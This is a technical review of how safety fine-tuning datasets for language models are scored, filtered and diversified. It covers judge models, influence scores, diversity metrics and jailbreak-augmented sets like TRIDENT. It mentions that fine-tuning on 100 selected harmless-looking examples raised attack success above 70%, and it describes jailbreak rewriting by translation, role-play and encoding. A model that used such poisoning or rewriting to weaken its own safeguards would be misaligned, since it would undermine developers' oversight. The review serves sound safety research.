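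Judges are usually compared with human raters, but human raters also disagree with each other, as the BeaverTails annotators did. A judge is unlikely to agree with individual raters much more often than they agree with each other. STAR-1's grades require even finer distinctions, such as whether a chain of thought deserves a 9 or a 10 for relevance. Models trained on the examples with perfect grades turned out safer, which is indirect evidence that the grades are meaningful.

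Curators can rely less on the judge by checking what they can by other means. Zheng and colleagues planned in advance which step of each synthetic trajectory would be unsafe, so they knew the right label before any judge saw it. Software checked the structure and the tool calls, while a language model graded realism and consistency and checked whether the planned step was actually unsafe. When GPT-5.4 wrote explanations for the training examples, the team discarded any that contradicted the known label.

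Even a perfect judge of correctness would miss some examples that weaken safety, because nothing in their text is wrong. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples that would change a model in much the same way as harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the model's attack success rate to over 70%, while fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised it to only 13%. According to the paper, toxicity filters and safety judges struggle to detect such cases. Finding them requires measuring how each example changes the model.

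### Policy-sensitive filtering

One way to estimate an example's usefulness is to measure how far the model's current behavior is from the desired behavior. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from a written safety policy and have a strong language model write harmful prompts that would violate it. The model in training then answers each prompt twice, once with the policy in its context and once without. Prompts where the two answers differ give the model something to learn. When the answers are similar, either the model already behaves as the policy requires or seeing the policy makes no difference.

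Wu and colleagues measure the divergence with a policy sensitivity score:

s(x) = ℓ(y_without | x) − ℓ(y_with | x)

Here y_without is the model's answer without the policy, and y_with is its answer with the policy. The function ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer when it does not see the policy. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length.

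Suppose that without the policy, the model complies with a request for a phishing email, and its answer has an average log-probability of −0.4. With the policy it refuses, but that refusal has an average log-probability of only −2.1 when the policy is removed. The score is the difference, −0.4 − (−2.1) = 1.7. If the model instead refuses a prompt both with and without the policy, and the values are −0.4 and −0.6, the score is only 0.2. Policy-sensitive filtering keeps the prompts with the highest scores.

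The filter selects only prompts, because the training needs no prewritten answers. The model answers each prompt without the policy, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a copy that is given the policy.

To test the filter, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either filtered or randomly chosen prompts, with the same training budget. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 25.9% of the time after training on random prompts and 12.4% after training on filtered ones. On Fortress, another set of adversarial prompts, the rates were 28.0% and 15.8%. Both versions of the model answered about as many of XSTest's harmless prompts, so filtering had not just made the model refuse more of everything. These results fit the finding in *DataRx* that models learn more from prompts they answer unsafely than from those they already refuse, but a graded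 score can also rank the prompts within each of those groups.

The score does not measure which of the two answers is better. A prompt may still rank near the top if the model misreads the policy and gives a bad answer with it, or if the policy changes only the tone of a refusal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real policies can be long, ambiguous and overlapping, which makes misreadings more likely. A judge could check the answers the model gives with the policy, so the two kinds of quality score complement each other.

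### Influence scores

Other methods estimate what training on an example would do to the model. An early and simple score was instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which Ming Li and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is the model's error in predicting an answer with the prompt, divided by its error without the prompt. If these errors are 1.2 and 2.0, the score is 0.6. A score close to 1 means that the prompt hardly helped the model predict the answer. Under IFD, such examples count as difficult and worth training on. But IFD measures only difficulty, and a harmful answer can be as difficult to predict as a safe one.

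Influence scores add a direction, taken from gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each adjustable parameter in the model, describing how the model's error on the example would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters to reduce the error, so if two examples have similar gradients, training on one should also reduce the error on the other.

LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this to select data for a particular skill. It takes a few examples of the skill and looks for training examples whose gradients point the same way. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, write the general form of such scores as

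s(z) = g_z · H⁻¹ g_target

where g_z is the gradient of candidate example z and g_target represents the behavior that the curator wants. The matrix H describes the curvature of the error, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. It is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model. *GradShield* (2026) names this as one reason why classical influence functions are hard to use here, and many methods approximate H or leave it out.

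For a safety target, the curator writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and subtracts the bad answer's gradient from the good one's. In a model with only two parameters, the good answer might have the gradient (2, −1) and the bad one (−1, 1), so g_target is (3, −2). Without H, a candidate with the gradient (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 + (−2) × 0 = 6, and training on it should make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. A candidate with the gradient (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −1, and training on it should make the good answer slightly less likely relative to the bad one.

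Lin and colleagues also give each target pair a weight:

π = p_good / (p_good + p_bad)

where p_good and p_bad are the model's average probabilities per token for the two answers. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is 0.75. Pairs on which the model already leans towards the good answer count for more, because a small amount of training can strengthen that tendency most easily. Lin and colleagues prove that this weighting gives at least as much improvement as equal weights on their measure of preference, provided the training step is very small. For safety data this has an uncomfortable consequence, since the risks that the model handles worst have the least say in which examples to keep. Policy-sensitive filtering has the opposite tendency and favors prompts on which the model is furthest from the desired behavior.

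*AgentDoG 1.5* used this method to select training data for its guard model, which checks whether anything unsafe happened in an agent's trajectory. The team first generated trajectories across the combinations in a risk taxonomy, removed malformed or inconsistent ones and thinned out the most common categories. As the target for the influence scores, they paired responses that identified a risk with responses that missed it. They then scored every example in the pool, using the simple form without H, and kept the highest-scoring ones, about 1,000. The 4-billion-parameter guard model trained on them reached an accuracy of 92.2% on R-Judge and 72.4% on ATBench, compared with 81.0% and 45.9% for the model it started from. But the training examples also contained reasoning by GPT-5.4, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection method alone.

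Lin and colleagues tested the selection step more directly by training a 4-billion-parameter guard model on subsets containing 20% to 80% of a private pool of about 2,000 safety examples. Every subset chosen by influence gave better results on ATBench than the full pool, and the best contained 40% of the examples, or about 800. The test used a small pool, one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that some of the discarded examples made the model perform worse.

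### Judges and influence scores compared

Lin and colleagues also compared influence scores with a judge model on a harder task. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one field can make it less honest in others. They mixed correct training data with mathematical mistakes, bad medical answers or insecure code, with the flawed examples making up between 1% and 50% of the total. Each method ranked the examples by estimated harm. For each ranking, the researchers removed the same number of examples from the top, retrained the model and measured how often it gave dishonest answers.

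| Method | Average dishonesty over 20 settings (%) |
|---|---|
| No removal | 57.2 |
| Random removal | 56.9 |
| Judge model | 57.0 |
| Influence score (PRISM) | 53.1 |

On average, the judge did no better than random removal, but its performance depended on the kind of error. Given one bad and one good example from one of the medical settings, it would have picked out the bad one 98% of the time. For mathematical mistakes with a Llama model, it would have done so 51% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A rubric about harm is of little use for finding mathematical mistakes, even if training on them makes a model less honest.

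The influence score had an advantage in this comparison because Lin and colleagues built its target from questions in the same honesty benchmark they used for the final test, while the judge was given only the training examples. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences in individual settings mean little.

Influence scores can also fail badly. With the same target data, LESS ranked harmful examples above harmless ones only 12% to 47% of the time, worse than guessing in all 20 settings. LESS had performed well in the team's tests of general skills, so a method that is good at choosing useful data may not be good at finding harmful data.

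### Scores that fit only one model

A curator can grade a dataset against a rubric once and publish the grades, but an example's usefulness has to be measured again for each model. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad medical answers alone, its dishonesty rate rose from 53.3% to 74.5%. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same kind of data fell from 52.9% to 52.2%. The answers would get the same rubric grade in both cases, but removing them matters far more for the Llama model.

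Repeating the measurement takes compute, because policy-sensitive filtering requires two new answers to every prompt and influence scores require a gradient for every candidate. The scores also go out of date as training changes the model. *GradAlign* (2026), which extends gradient-based selection to reinforcement learning, therefore adapts its choice of examples during training. *Data-DPO* (2026) needs less compute. It takes single training steps on a small sample of the data, measures which examples help the target model more, and trains a reward model to predict this for other examples. A new target model still needs a new reward model. The final selection also considers general quality and diversity.

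The right score also depends on what the training is for. Policy-sensitive filtering selects the examples that would change the model's behavior most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) recommends avoiding such examples, but it deals with models that are already safe and are learning another task, where large updates are more likely to undo the safety training. Its method first sets aside examples with very low or very high error, then keeps the remaining examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

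Lin and colleagues warn that if the target examples omit part of the desired behavior, the selected data may omit it too. This weakness affects all target-based scores and matters especially for safety. Suppose a curator's target pairs are curt refusals of requests about fraud, hacking and weapons, and none cover self-harm. A good answer to someone in a suicidal crisis should be warm and supportive, so its gradient may have little in common with the gradients of those refusals. The answer could then score low and be left out of the training set, even if a judge gave it full marks.

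## Measuring the diversity of a safety dataset

A quality score applies to one example at a time, so a set of only top-scoring examples can still contain nothing about self-harm. Diversity is a property of the whole set. To measure it, curators first have to decide what should vary, and at least four things can vary in safety data.

| What varies | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Steal a credit card" or "swipe someone's Visa" | Type-token ratio, distinct n-grams, self-BLEU |
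| Harmful intent | Fraud or stalking | Entropy over intent classes |
| Style of attack | A plain request or one hidden in a story | Share of prompts that use each style |
| Context | Unlocking one's own phone or a partner's | No standard measure |

For context, *OpenSafeIntent* suggests one possible measure: the share of tasks in a training set that come in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions.

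### Wording and intent

The standard measures of wording and intent can give opposite results, as two tiny sets of prompts show.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| How do I steal credit cards? | How do I forge a passport? |
| Teach me to swipe someone's Visa. | How do I poison a dog? |
| Best method for pinching bank cards? | How do I hack a bank? |
| Ways of taking another person's Mastercard? | How do I stalk a colleague? |

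The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Each set has 24 words. Only "cards" occurs twice in set A, so its ratio is 23/24. Set B has 12 different words, so its ratio is 12/24. The distinct n-gram ratio is the same calculation for runs of n words. For pairs of words, it is 20/20 for set A and 14/20 for set B.

Self-BLEU measures how much each prompt repeats the others, so a lower score means more variety. In a simplified version, one takes the share of a prompt's words and the share of its word pairs that also occur in the other prompts, multiplies the two and takes the square root. In "How do I forge a passport?", four of the six words and two of the five pairs recur, which gives √(4/6 × 2/5) = 0.52. Self-BLEU is the average over all the prompts. (The full version usually counts runs of up to four words and penalizes short texts.)

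Entropy measures how evenly the prompts are spread over a list of classes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the classes, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Set B has four intents, each with a share of 1/4, so H = −4 × 1/4 × (−2) = 2 bits. Set A has only one intent, so its entropy is 0. A more intuitive figure is 2^H, the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. It is 4 for set B and 1 for set A.

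| Measure | Set A | Set B | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.96 | 0.50 | A |
| Distinct word pairs | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.52 | A |
| Intent entropy (bits) | 0 | 2 | B |

Set A wins on every measure of wording, but a model trained on it would see only one kind of crime.

Wording measures also depend on text length. Common words keep recurring in a longer text, so its type-token ratio tends to be lower even if the writing is no more repetitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that all measures of this type correlated strongly with length in news articles and summaries, while self-BLEU did so only weakly. It recommends always reporting length alongside the scores and using the compression ratio, which is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. The ratio is higher for repetitive text and quick to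 compute, so it can substitute for many of the slower measures.

Prompts and answers need separate diversity measurements. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on general instruction sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples. More varied tokens in the prompts were associated with worse performance, but more varied answers were associated with better performance. In safety data, the answers can be far more repetitive than the prompts. For instance, every refusal in the *DataRx* experiment was the same sentence.

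### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings make it possible to compare prompts by meaning instead of wording. The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of prompts, but it can miss duplicates. Suppose for simplicity that each embedding is a single number. One set has prompts at 0, 0, 10 and 10. Another has prompts at 0, 3, 7 and 10. The average distance is 6.7 in the first set and 5.7 in the second, so the set with duplicates looks more diverse.

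Two other measures avoid this mistake. The average distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbor is 0 in the first set and 3 in the second. Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each prompt to the center of its cluster, for a fixed number of clusters. With two clusters, it is 0 for the first set and 9 for the second. But both measures would also be 0 for four copies of a single prompt, so they can't distinguish such a set from the first one, which contains two different requests.

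Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, proposed a compromise called NovelSum. It adds up the novelty of every example, which is

v(x) = Σ (1/r)^α × σ^β × d

The sum runs over all the other examples in the set, where d is each example's distance from x and r is its rank among x's neighbors, with 1 for the nearest. Close neighbors therefore get the most weight, but distant ones still count. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0.5. Leaving out the density factor σ for now, each prompt in the set with duplicates has a novelty of 0/1 + 10/2 + 10/3 = 8.3, for a total of 33.3. The other set totals 34.3, so it scores as slightly more diverse.

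The density factor σ is larger for examples in crowded parts of the full data pool, so distances there count for more. This is meant to account for cases such as two mathematics questions that have similar embeddings but teach different things. It could also help with similarly worded harmless and harmful prompts in safety data. But a region may also be crowded because the pool has hundreds of versions of the same scam, in which case σ overstates how much those versions add to the dataset's diversity.

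Yang and colleagues built 53 general instruction sets of 10,000 examples each, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each, and correlated the sets' diversity scores with the models' performance. They repeated the test on 25 sets with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A correlation of 1 would mean the score predicts performance perfectly.

| Measure | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Qwen |
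|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum did best with both models but is sensitive to its settings. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduced the Llama correlation to 0.76. The experiment measured how well models follow ordinary instructions, and the results could differ for safety because an embedding mixes a prompt's topic with its harmfulness. The three versions of a task in *OpenSafeIntent* probably have similar embeddings because they share a topic, while two harmless questions about gardening and tax law have very different ones. A safety dataset with widely spread embeddings may therefore cover many topics but few kinds of harm.

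Combining distances with risk categories reduces this problem. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this to select test questions about images. It scores each candidate by averaging how much it would raise the entropy over the risk categories and its distance from the most similar question already selected. A candidate can score well by belonging to a rare category or by being unlike the selected questions. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead groups texts by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups, so that paraphrases do not inflate the score.

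### Counting features inside a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a language model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts such as fraud. Another measure of a dataset's diversity is the number of different features it activates. If one prompt activates features for fraud, banking and questions, and another activates those for fraud, banking and violence, the two together cover four features.

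In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a feature as active only if its value exceeded a threshold, to exclude weak activations. Longer texts activated more features, with a correlation of 0.92. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues did so well by choosing the longest responses, but it also means a plain feature count partly measures length.

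Many features also have nothing to do with safety. Some respond to punctuation or programming syntax, so Li and colleagues, who built the LIS dataset, count only features that are active more often in safety data than in general data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, turned the count into a measure of coverage:

feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in a large reference set

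If the reference set activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, its coverage is 0.75. A language model classifies features as relevant based on the passages that activate them most.

They tested the measure on toxicity detection, in which a model learns to flag messages with harmful intent. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with detection performance, while the share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58. Measures of embedding spread correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance. In another experiment, they generated new training data to fill gaps in an existing set. Performance rose from 39.0 to 45.6 when they looked for gaps between clusters of embeddings, and to 62.6 when they looked for missing features.

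This is closer to safety fine-tuning than tests on ordinary instructions are, but recognizing a harmful message is easier than answering it well. Coverage also depends on the reference set, because a harm missing from that set can't appear as a gap. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) starts from the features instead. A judge model rates how useful each feature would be for safety training, and the developers then look for highly rated features that the existing data activates weakly or not at all.

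### How TRIDENT varies its prompts

TRIDENT, by Wu and colleagues, aims to diversify wording, intent and style of attack at the same time. The team started with the 14 harm domains used by Llama Guard 3. For each domain, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training generated realistic scenarios, then people who might appear in them, each with an occupation, a personality and a life history. It also generated people connected to them, to reach harms outside the 14 domains. The model then wrote a harmful request in each person's voice. A corrupt politician and a hacker want different things and use different words, so the personas add variety in both intent and wording.

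The team removed harmless requests with Llama Guard and near-copies with BLEU. GPT-4o-mini then answered each remaining request, pointing out the harm and suggesting something constructive. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples.

To add the third dimension, Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests with six known jailbreak methods, including translation, role-play and encoding. They picked one rewritten version at random and used it if it got past the defenses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This produced the 18,773 examples of TRIDENT-Edge.

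### TRIDENT compared with six other datasets

Wu and colleagues compared the wording of TRIDENT-Core with that of six other sets of harmful prompts. They also used GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts into 100 classes of malicious intent. One of the six sets, which the paper calls WildBreak, comes from *WildTeaming at Scale*.

| Dataset | Type-token ratio | Self-BLEU | Cluster inertia | Intent entropy (bits) |
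|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 0.09 | 0.13 | 41.2 | 5.19 |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 33.7 | 5.08 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.13 | 0.04 | 32.8 | 5.51 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.11 | 0.06 | 36.0 | 5.25 |
| WildBreak | 0.15 | 0.05 | 49.7 | 5.49 |
| WildChat | 0.12 | 0.04 | 35.8 | 5.56 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 0.18 | 0.04 | 56.5 | 6.21 |

The highest possible entropy over 100 classes is 6.64 bits. TRIDENT-Core has an entropy of 6.21 bits, the same as a dataset spread evenly over 74 classes. The other datasets' entropies are equivalent to an even spread over 34 to 47 classes.

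Safe-RLHF shows how varied wording can hide repeated intents in a real dataset. Its self-BLEU is almost as low as TRIDENT-Core's, but 67% of its prompts fell under violence when sorted into seven broad categories from another project.

The list of 100 classes favors TRIDENT because GPT-4o wrote the classes within the same 14 domains that the team had used to generate the data. Sets built around other categories were bound to look less even. The list also includes "sex education material" and "clinical depression", which are not malicious intents. Every class counts equally in the entropy, so adding prompts of this kind can raise a set's score.

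The seven-category taxonomy is a fairer test because it comes from outside the project. The largest category made up 28% of TRIDENT-Core, 32% of WildBreak and 55% to 86% of the others. TRIDENT-Core was also the most even in a second outside taxonomy, which has eight categories. Its lead is therefore real, but the ranking of the other datasets depends on the taxonomy. For example, WildChat had the highest entropy of the six datasets over the 100 classes, yet 55% of it fell into the sexual category in the seven-category taxonomy.

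To measure the diversity of attack styles, the team calculated the share of prompts that used each of ten common tactics. A prompt could use several. The tactics were no more evenly represented in TRIDENT-Edge, where the shares ranged from 7% to 61%, than in WildBreak, where each tactic appeared in at least 16% of the prompts.

### Safety after fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on 3,000 examples from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini graded the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5. Averaging the published results over seven tests gives these figures:

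| Training data | Harm score | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 38.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.02 | 31.7 |
| Safe-RLHF | 2.49 | 18.6 |
| WildChat | 2.44 | 16.6 |
| AttaQ | 2.21 | 13.0 |
| AART | 2.16 | 12.4 |
| WildBreak | 2.17 | 10.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 1.89 | 7.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a 14.29% reduction in harm score relative to the best rival, but its introduction reports 13.89%. The averages above give 12.9% relative to WildBreak. The paper also reports a 20% reduction in attack success rate, while the averages give 30%, or about three percentage points.

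Some of the tests favored TRIDENT-Edge, since one consisted of its own prompts and two others used jailbreak methods that also appear in its training data. A fourth drew on four of the rival datasets. On the remaining three tests, the attack success rate averaged 6.3% for TRIDENT-Edge and 7.3% for WildBreak, a much smaller lead. The lead was larger in two other models. On the StrongREJECT test, the rate for Gemma 7B was 18% after training on TRIDENT-Edge and 49% after training on WildBreak, and the rates for Mistral 7B were 8% and 15%. Li and colleagues later found that models trained on TRIDENT also refuse many harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

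The results also allow a rough check of whether intent entropy predicts safety. AART, AttaQ, WildBreak and WildChat came without answers. Wu and colleagues wrote answers for all four by the same method, so differences between the resulting models should come from the prompts. WildChat had the highest intent entropy of the four but led to the highest attack success rate. AttaQ had the lowest entropy and led to a lower attack success rate than WildChat. Four datasets are too few to rule out a link, but a curator should not choose between finished datasets on entropy alone.

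### Reducing one kind of diversity at a time

A better way to test whether diversity matters is to reduce one kind while keeping the rest of the data as similar as possible. To reduce the variety of wording, Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite the TRIDENT-Core prompts in simpler words. In a second version, they kept the original wording but selected the prompts most similar to one another. To test the variety of attack methods, they compared TRIDENT-Edge's mixture of methods with the same requests disguised by a single one.

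| Training data | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| **Wording** | |
| No safety training | 26.9 |
| Simpler words | 19.0 |
| Most similar prompts | 19.1 |
| Original TRIDENT-Core prompts | 12.3 |
| **Style of attack** | |
| No safety training | 36.9 |
| First method only | 23.9 |
| Second method only | 19.9 |
| Mixture of methods | 10.0 |

The two halves of the table use different tests, so only figures within the same half are comparable.

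Simplifying prompts is a more informative test of wording than choosing similar prompts, which probably also reduces the range of intents. But simplifying a request can remove details that made it difficult, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference of nearly seven points.

The benefit of mixing styles was clearest on attacks that used a different method from the training data. On one such test, attacks succeeded 49% of the time against the model trained on a single method, compared with 44% for the model without safety training and 9% for the model trained on the mixture. But every rewritten prompt in the mixture had been selected because it got past a Llama model's defenses. If the single-method prompts did not have to pass the same check, they were probably easier, which would explain part of the mixture's advantage.

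To test the effect of intent diversity, the researchers trained one model on only two of the 14 domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and another on the same number of examples from all 14, with prompts of similar length. The first model was slightly safer in its two domains and less safe in the others. The test prompts also came from TRIDENT-Core, so the experiment could not measure safety against harms that the dataset's generator had never produced.

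## How filters change the mix of risk categories

A quality filter can change a dataset's mix of risks without ever looking at a category label. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 examples about fraud and 1,000 about self-harm, and a judge model passes 40% of the fraud examples and 10% of the self-harm ones. That leaves 400 and 100. Fraud's share has risen from 50% to 80%, and the entropy over the two categories has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.72. In general,

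new share = old share × pass rate of the category / pass rate of the whole pool

Fraud's share after filtering is 0.5 × 0.40 / 0.25 = 0.8. The shares stay the same only if every category has the same pass rate. A stricter filter produces the same split if the ratio between the pass rates is unchanged, so pass rates of 4% and 1% would also give 80/20. The effects of successive filters multiply. A second filter with the original pass rates of 40% and 10% would leave 160 fraud examples and 10 about self-harm, a split of 94/6.

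### Why pass rates differ

Answers about rarer harms may be worse because whoever writes them has had less practice with those harms. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright questions out of its harm test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The paper suggests that its training data lacked decent copyright examples, though the written principles behind the training may also have been at fault. A good judge would reject most of the poor answers in such a category, making the category even rarer.

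Judges can also be stricter on some topics than on others, depending on what their rubric covers. The GPT-4o-mini judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It kept a preference pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Reckless financial advice doesn't obviously fall under any of those four categories, so the judge might label both responses safe and drop the pair. In the filtered dataset, unqualified professional advice made up 1.3% of the training prompts and political campaigning 1.7%. The paper doesn't report their shares before filtering, so these categories may have been just as rare in the original data.

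Deduplication usually has the opposite effect because duplicates cluster in popular categories. If 60% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the self-harm prompts were near-copies, deduplication would leave 400 fraud prompts and 800 self-harm prompts. The judge would then pass 160 and 80 of these, respectively, a split of 67/33 instead of 80/20. A curator who counts the prompts in each category after every step can see which filter caused a shift.

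### Quotas, down-sampling and entropy bonuses

The most direct remedy is a quota, a fixed number of examples per category. With 400 fraud and 100 self-harm examples left, an equal quota would keep 100 of each and discard 300 fraud examples that had passed the judge. Alternatively, the curator could keep the 250 best examples in each category. This would preserve the size of the dataset, but it would include 150 self-harm examples that the judge had rejected.

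In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared quotas with random sampling. They started with 2,483 safety examples and had a language model label their harm categories. They then added a small selection of them to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture. A reward model scored the harmfulness of its answers to 700 test prompts from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

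| Safety examples added | Random | Equal per category | Equal per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The quota helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered the score by 0.16. It made no difference at 500 and lowered the score by only 0.04 at 1,000. One likely reason is that small random samples can miss rare categories. A category that makes up 1% of the pool would contribute only one or two examples to a random sample of 150. Pham and colleagues also picked the most typical examples of each category, those closest to the center of its embeddings. This gave a score of 1.23 at 150 examples but 0.60 at 1,000, which was slightly worse than random sampling, perhaps because typical examples soon become repetitive.

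Down-sampling removes examples from common categories and leaves rare ones intact, as STAR-1's balancing rule does. It suits very large pools. Liu and colleagues balanced the training data for their guard model by safety label and by nine types of risk, which cut it by 28%, from 1,121,574 examples to 811,897. They still had plenty of data, and they kept sparse categories such as politically sensitive content. But down-sampling cannot add examples to a category that has too few.

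An entropy bonus is more flexible, because an excellent example from a common category can still beat a mediocre one from a rare category. Zhu and colleagues, who used one to build their image benchmark, calculate it as

bonus = (H after adding the example − H before) / log K

where H is the entropy over the categories and K is the number of categories. Their algorithm adds this bonus to each candidate's other scores, selects the candidate with the highest total, and then recalculates all the scores before selecting the next.

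Suppose the algorithm has selected eight fraud examples and two self-harm examples. Another self-harm example would raise the entropy from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, a bonus of 0.12, while another fraud example would lower it to 0.68, a penalty of 0.04. With 800 fraud and 200 self-harm examples selected, the bonus would be only 0.0016 and the penalty 0.0004. The other parts of the score, such as how harmful an answer the question tends to elicit, don't shrink as the set grows, so a curator building a large dataset would have to keep increasing the weight on the bonus.

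### Generating examples for the gaps

If a category is nearly empty, the only solution is to find or write more examples. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of images paired with text, found no examples of malware requests in which both the image and the text hid the danger well. It used GPT-4o and hand-written rules to create the missing combinations, and four people checked the results. Each of the nine categories ended up with between 7.4% and 14.8% of the 3,801 pairs.

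*Data Advisor* automated the search for gaps in 2024. It repeats three steps:

1. **Summarize:** A language model keeps a list of the safety issues in the dataset and adds a short line for each new one.
2. **Find a weakness:** The model reads the list and names a kind of harm that is missing from it.
3. **Generate:** A model writes ten prompts about that harm, using earlier prompts as examples of the format.

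For example, if the list contains self-harm, violence and illegal activities, the second step might yield cyberbullying, and the third might yield a prompt about spreading rumors online. About 1,000 rounds produced 10,000 prompts, and a Llama 2 chat model wrote safe answers to them.

The researchers compared this with Self-Instruct, a standard method in which a model writes new prompts by imitating earlier ones and isn't given a list of gaps to fill. They generated 10,000 prompts with each method, using the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then mixed each set with 9,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three base models of the same size (Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon) on each mixture. Llama Guard judged whether the answers were safe.

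| Test | Safe answers before training (%) | Average gain, Self-Instruct (points) | Average gain, Data Advisor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, 11 categories | 26.4 to 47.3 | 41.5 | 51.6 |
| BeaverTails, 14 categories | 50.7 to 57.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 |

Data Advisor also led to slightly better results on a general knowledge test, by 1.6 points on average.

The gains varied by category. On CatQA, the two methods' harmful rates differed most for economic harm (24 points), followed by adult content, child abuse and illegal activity (20 points each). Harmful rates fell to zero for adult content, child abuse, hate and harassment, and tailored financial advice. On BeaverTails, the rates differed most for organized crime and terrorism (28 points). Each CatQA category has only 50 questions, so a 24-point difference is 12 questions.

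The improvement may come partly from more varied wording in the prompts, not only from better coverage of risks. In Data Advisor's prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with less than 42% in Self-Instruct's. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

The loop was fairly reliable: the summary was accurate in 84% of the rounds, and 75% of the suggested weaknesses were new. But new harms are not necessarily important. Later suggestions included "conceptual discombobulation" and "moral dilemma inducing". The model is instructed to explore harms creatively, with no guidance on how common or serious they should be. The list also contains no counts, so the model can use it to identify missing harms but not harms with few prompts. Ten prompts about terrorism are enough to put it on the list, and after that the model has no basis for requesting more.

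### Adjusting the training instead

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and adjust the training to focus on weak categories. Ordinary DPO applies the same rule to every preference pair, whatever its category. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own safety margin, which sets how demanding the training is. The margin tightens while the model gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes as it improves. In tests on two models, this method improved average helpfulness and harmlessness compared with six other preference-training methods, and narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe categories.

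A tighter margin can only strengthen the effect of pairs that remain after filtering, so it cannot help a category that the filter has emptied. If a category has ten pairs and three have the wrong response marked as chosen, a tighter margin would also strengthen the effect of those three errors.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) instead makes the adjustment while the model is in use. For each category, it averages the model's internal activity on safe examples and on unsafe ones. It then checks which average the current activity resembles more, using a threshold calibrated separately for each category. This method also needs good examples of every category to calculate the averages and set the thresholds.

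### Limits of risk taxonomies

All of these remedies depend on the labels, and many harmful requests fit several categories. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details as privacy, but it could just as well count as criminal behavior. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) assigns every prompt to exactly one of 12 categories, and *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) puts each topic in the subcategory that fits it best, although it acknowledges that several overlap. With one label per prompt, the shares add up to 100%, but a dataset full of phishing requests could appear to contain almost no fraud if they were all labeled as privacy. Allowing several labels causes a different problem, because 100 phishing prompts labeled both "fraud" and "privacy" would fill two quotas of 100.

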